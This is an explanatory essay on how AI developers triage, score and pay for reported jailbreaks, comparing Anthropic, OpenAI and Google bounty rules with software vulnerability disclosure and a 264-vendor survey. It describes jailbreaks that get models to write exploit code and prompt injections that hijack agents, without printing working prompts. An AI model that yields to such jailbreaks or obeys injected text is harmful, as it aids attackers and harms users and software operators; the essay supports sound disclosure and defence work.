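# How AI companies respond to reported jailbreaks, and when generated code counts as a safeguard failure

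## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the path of a report

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should stop. Safeguards are the developer's measures against misuse, from training the model to refuse dangerous requests to checking afterwards how customers used it. People outside the AI companies regularly find jailbreaks, and some report them to the developer. Some developers run a vulnerability disclosure programme, an official channel with stated rules for reporting flaws. Some run a bug bounty, a disclosure programme that pays for qualifying reports. Both come from software security, where flaws are usually easier to recognise.

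Developers and people who report jailbreaks disagree about whether a safeguard has failed when a model writes code that could be used in an attack. Much security code is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. A few lines of code that prove to a company that its server is vulnerable also show an intruder how to get in. Someone who gets a model to write code it normally refuses to write has reason to report a failure, and the developer may answer that the code is everyday defensive work. That happened in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described the result as a borderline case. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another claim from the days after the launch, which Anthropic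 also declined to accept as a real jailbreak.

### The layers of safeguard

For Fable 5, Anthropic names four kinds of safeguard: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Safety training produces trained refusals, in which the model itself declines a request. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what it allows and prohibits. Access controls determine who may use which model. Mythos 5, for example, shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. In offline monitoring, the company looks for patterns of misuse after the event.

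Classifiers can block many jailbreaks that a model's training alone does not stop. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training, and 4.4 per cent of the time once classifiers were added. These are the developer's own figures for a model long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how reliably models refuse today, but they show why a developer would not rely on refusals alone.

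Each layer examines something different, so a request can pass one and fail another. A prompt may get the model to comply, but a classifier may then block the answer before the user has read it. The model may also decline a request that the classifier rates as harmless. If code gets past both, the developer may still notice it later when reviewing an account that has repeatedly triggered the classifiers. A report that "the model agreed to help" can therefore be accurate about a breach in one layer but a poor guide to what an attacker would have obtained.

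Anthropic also sets its classifier to block some probably harmless requests as a precaution, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more refusals of reasonable requests so that fewer harmful ones would slip past. A jailbreak can therefore defeat the classifier but produce only material from the margin. The reporter and the developer can then describe the same event differently and both be accurate, because the reporter judges the result by what the classifier blocks and the developer judges it by what the classifier is meant to prevent.

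### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. The distinction matters because Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offers rewards only for universal jailbreaks.

For a bounty programme on a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the 183 active participants had managed this. A public demonstration in February 2025 used eight questions and attracted 339 people, four of whom cleared all eight levels. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline, because it needed substantial reworking for some of the questions.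 It decided that the other two did not meet its criteria.

Anthropic's 2026 scheme adds a category below these, the minor jailbreak, which elicits behaviour in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behaviour, but not the core harms. The scheme rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. That seems right as a rule of thumb, though Anthropic's later draft severity scale allows exceptions. Assessors can raise the rating of a narrow technique if it uncovers, for example, a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

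### One report, from receipt to publication

Suppose a security researcher, Ines, finds a way to prompt a coding model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a popular software library. Ines is hypothetical, but real reports can stall in the same places as hers.

Ines must first find the right address. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers didn't know about the existing channels, and that developers often kept two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered one form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats and another route for security vulnerabilities in the company's systems. Ines's finding fits neither, though Anthropic has since opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks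 of Fable 5. If she writes to customer support instead, the support team may overlook or undervalue her report, or disclose it by accident. Five national cybersecurity bodies warned of these risks in joint guidance in July 2026, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

Ines may get a message confirming that her report arrived. If it gives no sign that anyone assessed her finding, it is an acknowledgement without review. The developer assesses reports through triage, which means sorting them by validity, severity and responsible team. Triage begins with an attempt to reproduce what Ines saw. To do that, the developer needs to know which model and version she used and how she reached it, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ask only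 for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so staff who try the prompt a few times and get refusals may close the report even though Ines may be right.

The next test is scope, meaning the kinds of finding a programme accepts. Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but admits only three to its vulnerability programme; complaints about content go elsewhere. A genuine finding can therefore be rejected solely because of its type. If Ines's report is in scope, someone rates its severity. The rating may depend on capability gain, or uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model's output that other available tools would not allow. If an older, freely available model can write the same exploit, the developer may mark her report as informational and take no further action.

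A fix might mean retraining a classifier, which can lead it to flag more harmless requests. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic conceded that its new classifier would do so during routine coding and debugging. A developer may reasonably decide that a minor jailbreak does not justify these extra false alarms. Ines would want the developer to explain that decision, but it may tell her only that the matter is closed. Payment depends on the programme's rules, and a narrow jailbreak often earns nothing even when the developer fixes it.

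If Ines wants to publish, she could follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Some programmes do not allow this. For example, participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. She will also want a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith researchers, because her tests look much like attempted misuse in the developer's logs.

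### What software security supplies

Ordinary software has older and firmer arrangements for handling reported flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers discovery, reporting, validation, prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix, and assigns tasks at each phase to the finder, the vendor, a coordinator and those who run the software. The coordinator matters when several vendors share a flaw or when a vendor stops responding. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, aims to disclose simultaneously with the vendor and reporter, so that users get clear information in time to act on it.

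A second inheritance is a common name for each flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme authorises organisations, many of them software suppliers, to assign identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The same definition speaks of conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Three of the rules bear on jailbreaks, although their authors were writing about products in general:

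- Those who assign identifiers should not normally count the bypassing of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- They must not count general-purpose, deliberately malicious code as a vulnerability.
- They must not decide solely on the type of technology, and the rules mention artificial intelligence by name.

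A safety classifier is a clear case of imperfect detection, so a developer could cite the first rule as a reason not to give a jailbreak an identifier. Under the third rule, it can't refuse merely because the product is an AI model. For its own products, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs them to other channels.

The field uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, because an identifier does not show how severe the flaw is. National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* gives the current version's bands as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above). It also states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, since a severe flaw poses no danger if nobody runs the affected program. Version 4.0 lets the affected organisation account for how far exploitation has progressed,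 and Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists the possible values as attacked, proof-of-concept, unreported and not defined. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, but Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Bugs, outputs and four kinds of code

Part of the difficulty is that a software bug breaks a specification. If a program lets one customer read another's files, it violates its design, engineers can usually trigger the fault at will, and patching the faulty code removes it. For a model's output, the specification is often a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what people may use its models for, and these policies are written in general terms. The contrast is not absolute, since the CVE definition also allows for implicit policy. But Longpre and colleagues, who define an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of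 an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, concede that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute.

According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), another difference is that a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. One bad answer may be a fluke. Repairs are statistical too. Anthropic says its new classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. That is a strong result for a classifier, whereas a patch to a login page would be expected to work every time.

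Beyond a general policy, Anthropic sorts cyber uses into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. This helps, but legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ, the company says, in who is doing it and under what authorisation, which cannot be determined from the code.

Reports that a model wrote "malicious code" can conflate four kinds of code that call for different responses.

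Malware is software built to do harm, such as ransomware or spyware. Anthropic prohibits help with developing, improving or debugging it, because attackers gain far more from that help than defenders do. If a jailbreak produces working malware, nearly everyone would agree that a safeguard failed.

A proof of concept is code that shows that a software vulnerability can be exploited. It may only crash a test program, or it may be close to a usable weapon. Defenders ask for this code. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers for open-source projects wanted reporters to supply proofs of concept, along with tests and proposed patches. Anthropic nevertheless classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use and intends Fable 5 to block it until the company can better restrict access to known good actors.

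A patch fixes a vulnerability, and a test checks that it stays fixed. The test often does this by trying to trigger the original flaw, so it can contain much of what a proof of concept contains. Anthropic treats fixing already identified vulnerabilities as benign, but acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work backwards from a patch to an exploit.

When a model writes insecure code by mistake in response to an ordinary request, its safeguards against misuse have not failed. The user has not jailbroken the model, and a classifier that looks for dangerous requests has nothing to flag. If the code ships in a product, the flaw may still receive a CVE identifier. At the CVE forum, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that AI can identify legitimate vulnerabilities and still recommend weak fixes. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 per cent of AI-generated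 fixes needed no human changes, and that people still review them.

Most of the disagreement is about the middle ground, especially proofs of concept and tests. Some people think model output does not belong in a bug bounty, whatever the code does. Others would pay only for severe jailbreaks, which leaves most narrow findings without a reward. In the Fable 5 case, the US government imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, while Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on capability gain, meaning whether the code gave an attacker anything that weaker models would not. Reporters also care whether a developer explains its decision or merely confirms receipt. The company grading a report is usually the one whose safeguard is in question, which creates a potential conflict of interest.

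## The case for keeping model output out of bug bounties

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws in its services and nothing for jailbreaks. According to The Verge's *OpenAI offers bug bounty for ChatGPT*, the exclusion covered malicious code as well as malicious text. OpenAI said these problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often needed substantial research. It directed people who found them to a model feedback page. The company has since opened bounties for some safety findings, including a Safety Bug Bounty in 2026, but several other large developers still keep jailbreaks out of their main programmes, and not only to save money.

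### Why a jailbreak is hard to pay for

In March 2023, a month before OpenAI's programme began, a hacker known as rez0 revealed 80 unreleased or experimental plugins for ChatGPT. According to rez0, OpenAI patched the flaw within a day of the hacker's post about it. A patch like that fixes the flaw for everyone at once. A jailbreak gets past a tendency that the model learned in training, and there may be no single place to repair that failure. A developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt and find that a reworded version still works.

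Google makes a similar argument about product features. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI issues until October 2025, define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Google would usually keep the feature and add protections against large-scale exploitation. Writing security code is such a feature because it is dual use.

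*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares AI models to spell-checkers. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. On this view, people now expect AI developers to prevent harm that they would once have blamed on the user. The comparison is less persuasive when a developer has advertised its safeguards, since spell-checker makers don't promise to prevent abuse. If a developer tells customers and governments that its model will not write exploits, they can fairly regard any exploit it writes as a failure to keep that promise.

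A bounty also needs evidence that staff can check. Anthropic pays nothing under its security bounty for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Meta excludes AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", as Piao and colleagues report. Microsoft describes an adversarial perturbation, a type of manipulated input, as one that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A jailbreak that works once in twenty attempts would not fit that description, but it might still be dangerous if an attacker can easily retry. A programme could handle variable output by asking for a success rate over a stated number of attempts, though assessing reports would then take more work.

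Harm is harder to establish for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw, which lets an attacker into someone else's account. In a jailbreak, the person at the keyboard asked for the output and received it. Whether anyone suffers depends on what that person does next, against which target and with whose permission, and the transcript shows none of this. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* says that reports with no clear victim, where the attack affects only the attacker's own experience, will most likely be out of scope. Google has also rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason not to pay someone who got a chatbot to insult them, but a poor reason to exclude working malware, because its victims are outside the conversation.

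In its first table of AI findings, Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. One of its examples was finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which publicly available static analysis tools (programs that examine code without running it) could already do. Requiring a capability gain is sensible, but the example is out of date. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* notes that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly security release in March 2026, started using Anthropic's Mythos in about April, and fixed 966 in its September release. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, but a developer can no longer assume that a model finds only what an older scanner would have found.

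Jailbreaks are also hard to count, and a programme that pays per flaw has to decide when two reports describe the same one. Anthropic's security bounty rewards only the first report of a duplicate, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. Suppose two people find different wordings that lead a model to write ransomware. If the underlying cause is the model's imperfect training, the first person gets the bounty and every later jailbreak of that model is a duplicate. If each wording counts separately, the developer owes money for as many wordings as people can invent. Grouping reports by technique avoids both results, but someone must then decide whether two techniques are the same, and a reporter who stands to lose money has an incentive to dispute the decision.

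### The fear of endless reports

Bug bounties for ordinary software already receive more reports than they can handle. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level and says the average report has tripled in length. TechRadar reports that the developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool and software library, announced the end of their bounty in late January 2026.

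These figures are for ordinary bugs, and jailbreak reports could be worse in some respects. An invalid software report is usually wrong about the facts, and an engineer who knows the code can show that. A jailbreak transcript is more likely to be genuine, because anyone with an account can produce one without knowing how to program. The assessor then has to decide whether the output is harmful and whether it gives an attacker anything new. For exploit code, that can mean building a test system and running the code on it. Offering a small payment for any prohibited output would attract many people who had found nothing important.

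Google's response to its own flood of reports suggests a less drastic remedy than excluding the whole category. It paused one class of report, kept accepting others about the open-source supply chain, pointed researchers to its other programmes and promised an update in early 2027. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept for its security bounty and may close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable". A jailbreak programme could also set conditions, such as success on a fixed list of prohibited questions, which Anthropic has required in its classifier tests. The volume of reports is therefore a strong reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to pay for none.

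One remedy, publishing reports after a fix, would work poorly for jailbreaks. Google will automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix, partly so that other researchers can learn from valid work. If a developer did the same with jailbreaks, it might give readers a technique that still worked on a competitor's model.

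### What the large developers exclude now

Google announced a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for AI-related reports under earlier rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as out of scope. A prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and treat it as instructions.

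The programme does pay for attacks with certain results:

- changes to a victim's account or data
- leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval
- theft of a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work
- lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment
- unauthorised use of server-side features
- persistent denial of service

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 for reports of similar attacks on a standard product such as AI Studio.

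Google's list narrows the exclusion of prompt injection. If a hostile email causes an AI assistant to delete its owner's files, the attacker has changed a victim's data, which is on the list, so the report should qualify on the basis of that harm. If the same email only made the assistant write something silly, Google would have no reason to pay.

Google directs reports about model content to the feedback function inside each product. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, the company does this because the feedback function records the context and model version, which safety staff need to diagnose the model's behaviour. Google's earlier advice, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, was more flexible. The company encouraged people to send detailed reports through its Bug Hunters programme first, and allowed journalists, academics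 and security researchers to use the feedback buttons as well.

The metadata argument has some force, because most of the AI reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined do not collect precise version details. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. They could only flag a response as, for example, offensive or unsafe. Google would learn which model produced the response, but not how to prevent another like it. Both are campaigning for better reporting channels. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Their complaint is easy to check, however, because the feedback buttons are public.

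Anthropic handles reports of jailbreaks and security flaws through separate programmes. The May 2026 version of its security bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people who find these to email a separate address with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. The bounty still covers flaws in the software around the model. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways to bypass the permission request that Claude Code, its coding tool, displays before running a command, though it warns that it may close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. If a user allows Claude Code to edit files without asking, and another program on the computer then executes one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible for having chosen the setting.

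Anthropic's security exclusion mainly determines which team handles a report, because the company also runs the model safety bounty and the programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, offers only a safety email address as an alternative, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote its bounty rules: "model issues are out of scope". They put Meta in the same group because it excludes jailbreaks and model content from its disclosure programme. They write that such programmes concentrate on traditional security problems such as theft of company data, access to other users' accounts and faulty authentication.

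Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had revised its AI-related rules more often than any other vendor they studied, mainly to refine its criteria and prices. Microsoft has a separate severity classification for AI systems. In 2023, it and Google became the first vendors to state that they accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. This attack exploits the model's answers and leaves the surrounding software intact, so Microsoft and Google pay for some attacks carried out entirely through a model's output, provided that the attacker takes something that belongs to someone else.

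### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues examined how far this pattern extends beyond the best-known companies. They sampled companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a technology research firm, in nine AI categories, from model providers and code assistants to data science platforms. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies. They left out firms that had only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on three bounty platforms and through search engines, and then checked the company's own site.

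They found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent, though about a quarter of those 96 published some information about their security. Of the whole sample, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty and 16 per cent ran a disclosure programme without payment, while 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact. Data science and machine-learning platforms lacked a channel most often, at 68 per cent, and model providers least often, at 8 per cent. A person who jailbreaks a leading chatbot can therefore usually find a security policy, even if it excludes jailbreaks.

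Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then coded the rest. The counts below show how often the policies placed some of the main types of finding in or out of scope.

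| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

With only eleven mentions among 264 companies, the jailbreak figures mostly show how few vendors have addressed the subject. Overall, though, vendors readily accept a finding they can describe as a breach of a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, but are much less likely to accept one they describe by its technique or the offensive content it produced. Vendors are also split almost evenly on harmful or insecure output, which counts against any claim that the industry has agreed to keep content out of bounties.

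Vendors that explained why they exclude AI findings of all kinds most often cited a lack of demonstrable impact, a reason eight of them gave. Seven said the findings were expected model behaviour, five cited poor reproducibility, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two argued that they could not patch the problem, although OpenAI and Google have given that argument prominence.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 vendors into three postures. They classed 46 as proactive because these companies tell researchers how to report AI flaws, and 115 as silent because they had a policy or contact but had not updated it for AI. They classed the remaining 103 as restrictive, but only seven of these expressly refused AI reports, while the other 96 had no reporting channel at all. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. Silent vendors may also fix AI flaws.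 The maker of the code editor Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy does not mention AI.

The proactive group includes 29 companies that just added AI products or flaws to their existing rules, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, that sent AI reports to a separate channel without rewards. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic are among the nine that the researchers call active supporters. Since this is the most welcoming category, a company can evidently take AI security seriously and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks. Vendors generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

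The researchers also compared the policies with public incidents and academic work. According to Piao and colleagues' summary, the final version of the study uses 320 incidents from the public AI Incident Database, to which journalists, researchers and users contribute, and 260 articles from leading security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such issues. Academic security researchers, like the vendors, concentrated on technical attacks. Vendors also tended to act late. Google and Microsoft put model extraction in scope seven years after researchers published the first such attack in 2016, though the delay for attacks on chatbots was much shorter.

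This gap does not prove that vendors should pay for reports of toxic output. Misinformation naturally draws press coverage, while a company may quietly fix a technical flaw that never enters any database. Piao and colleagues more modestly recommend that vendors track content problems through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring. Their policy data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic opened its programme for Fable 5, so the survey is more informative about the many smaller vendors than about those two companies today.

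### Whether developers can fix jailbreaks

Google says that fixing content issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and dispute. It has also told researchers that fully mitigating jailbreaking may never be feasible. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because a developer may be able to block a reported jailbreak within days and still have no prospect of preventing all future ones.

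The critics have the stronger argument about how quickly individual jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They give no figures, but current safeguards are designed in a way that makes this plausible, because a safety classifier is separate from the model and a developer can retrain it without retraining the model. Anthropic did this after the Amazon report on Fable 5. The "long-term, model-wide safety training" that Kotsovinos and Flynn describe is the slowest kind of repair.

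Google's critics tend not to discuss the false alarms that a retrained classifier can cause. The risk may be greater when the classifier learns to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, because it has to generalise and may block legitimate requests that resemble them.

Google's argument about complete mitigation is stronger, since years of work on safeguards have not eliminated jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. They also cite a more recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when they wrote in August 2026, to help with cyberattacks.

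The supply of jailbreaks does vary with the quality of the defence. Only two of the four models produced that many, which suggests that the others were harder to break. Anthropic's classifier bounty, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, also showed that a developer can measure how much effort attackers spend and try to increase it. Outside reports help developers do this even when each one leads only to a partial fix.

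Ordinary software has never met the standard of complete mitigation either. Piao and colleagues cite the security engineer Ross Anderson, who described the industry's habit of shipping a product first and getting it right by the third version. They see AI companies heading the same way, adding filters to models that nobody can make fully secure. Software companies began paying for bugs while expecting to find more, but they could usually confirm that a particular bug was real and that a particular patch had removed it. A jailbreak programme would need equivalents of both checks, such as a threshold for how reliably and how widely the technique works, and a repeat of the same test after the repair.

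## The case for paying only for severe jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic already run bounties with a severity threshold. Each company gives accepted researchers a list of dangerous questions about biology and offers its full reward for a single technique that works on every question. They pay nothing for most other jailbreaks, even those that produce working exploit code. The companies thus take a middle position, paying for the few findings that could contribute to a catastrophe and handling the rest through other channels or not at all.

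Such payments are recent. When Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. The report slightly overstated this, because Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models.

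### Why developers single out universal jailbreaks

The main reason given in Anthropic's 2024 announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, is that the company wanted to find the most significant weaknesses in high-risk domains, namely cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Breadth matters in these domains because an attack may take several steps. Anthropic later explained in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover all the steps. Someone who gets only one answer about growing a pathogen still has to find the remaining steps elsewhere.

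In June 2026, Anthropic said it was probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust, and predicted many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It hoped that it and its partners would find the major ones before attackers did. If a company already assumes that minor jailbreaks exist, it learns little about how safe the model is from one more example. The example may still help staff retrain a classifier, but perhaps not enough to justify a payment.

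Staff time is a further constraint. Anthropic (2025) restricted its May 2025 round to invited researchers so it could give them timely feedback. Few people can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would work, and testing it by following the instructions would be unsafe. A fixed list of questions makes judging easier because experts can decide in advance what a dangerous answer to each one would contain.

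OpenAI puts more weight on whether it can fix the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, reports to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty must concern an issue that clear steps can resolve, and the company "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". On this view, reporting that clever prompts sometimes get past a model's safeguards amounts to asking for a better model.

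The case for paying only for severe jailbreaks is stronger for biology than for code. A jailbreak that reveals one step in making a biological weapon still leaves the attacker with a lot to do, but one working exploit for a widely used program may be all an intruder needs. Anthropic's draft scale accounts for this by making an exception for narrow techniques that uncover a critical flaw, while a bounty that pays only for broad jailbreaks does not.

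### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams sort the reports and can move them between this programme and the older security bounty. Much of the scope concerns agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. The following findings qualify:

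- text from an attacker that takes control of a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information
- an agent that performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale, or another action that could plausibly cause material harm
- model output that reveals proprietary information related to the model's reasoning, or a flaw that exposes other company secrets
- ways to get round controls on automated use, manipulate the signals that mark an account as trustworthy, or evade a suspension or ban

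OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope. It also excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". Its examples are a model that uses rude language or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. Few people would object to those examples, but they don't show how OpenAI handles a jailbreak whose harm the reporter can demonstrate.

In such cases, OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw outside the listed categories if it opens a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would fix it. Ines, the hypothetical researcher who got a coding model to write an exploit for a known flaw in a software library, could make a reasonable case that her finding qualifies. But the people at risk are those who run the library, who may not be OpenAI's users, and the remedy might be to retrain a classifier, which OpenAI may not regard as a discrete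 step. Before she does the work, she can't predict whether OpenAI will pay for it.

OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least 50 per cent of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high because a single success can cause substantial damage. The objection has force, because an attack that works one time in ten will still hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read the hostile text.

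A high bar saves staff time, however, because less reliable attacks take more attempts to confirm. Suppose an assessor tries a genuine attack five times. If it works half the time, the chance that all five fail is about 3 per cent. If it works one time in ten, the chance is 59 per cent, and the assessor will probably reject a valid report. The forum post also quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable exploits if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke, so the bar may be more flexible than the launch announcement suggests.

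The rewards are modest. Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT put the maximum at $7,500 at launch, when OpenAI's security bounty went up to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company increased its security rewards in November. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. These increases apply to software flaws, so a researcher who can find either kind of problem has a strong financial reason to look for bugs in the code around the model.

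According to the forum post, published while OpenAI was running a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, the safety programme had rewarded only six findings since July 2025, some months before the public launch. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also considers that few people know about the programme or that the company is reluctant to pay. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected some of them. The author says the company does not reveal what it has accepted or why.

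### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in biology, through private programmes. The first, in July 2025, covered only ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical risks. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions in a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several different prompts. Participants had to be invited or have their applications accepted, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

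That September OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5, again with ten questions and the same rewards. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not set off moderation. This makes sense if the aim is to test all the safeguards together, since a real attacker would also have to get past them all.

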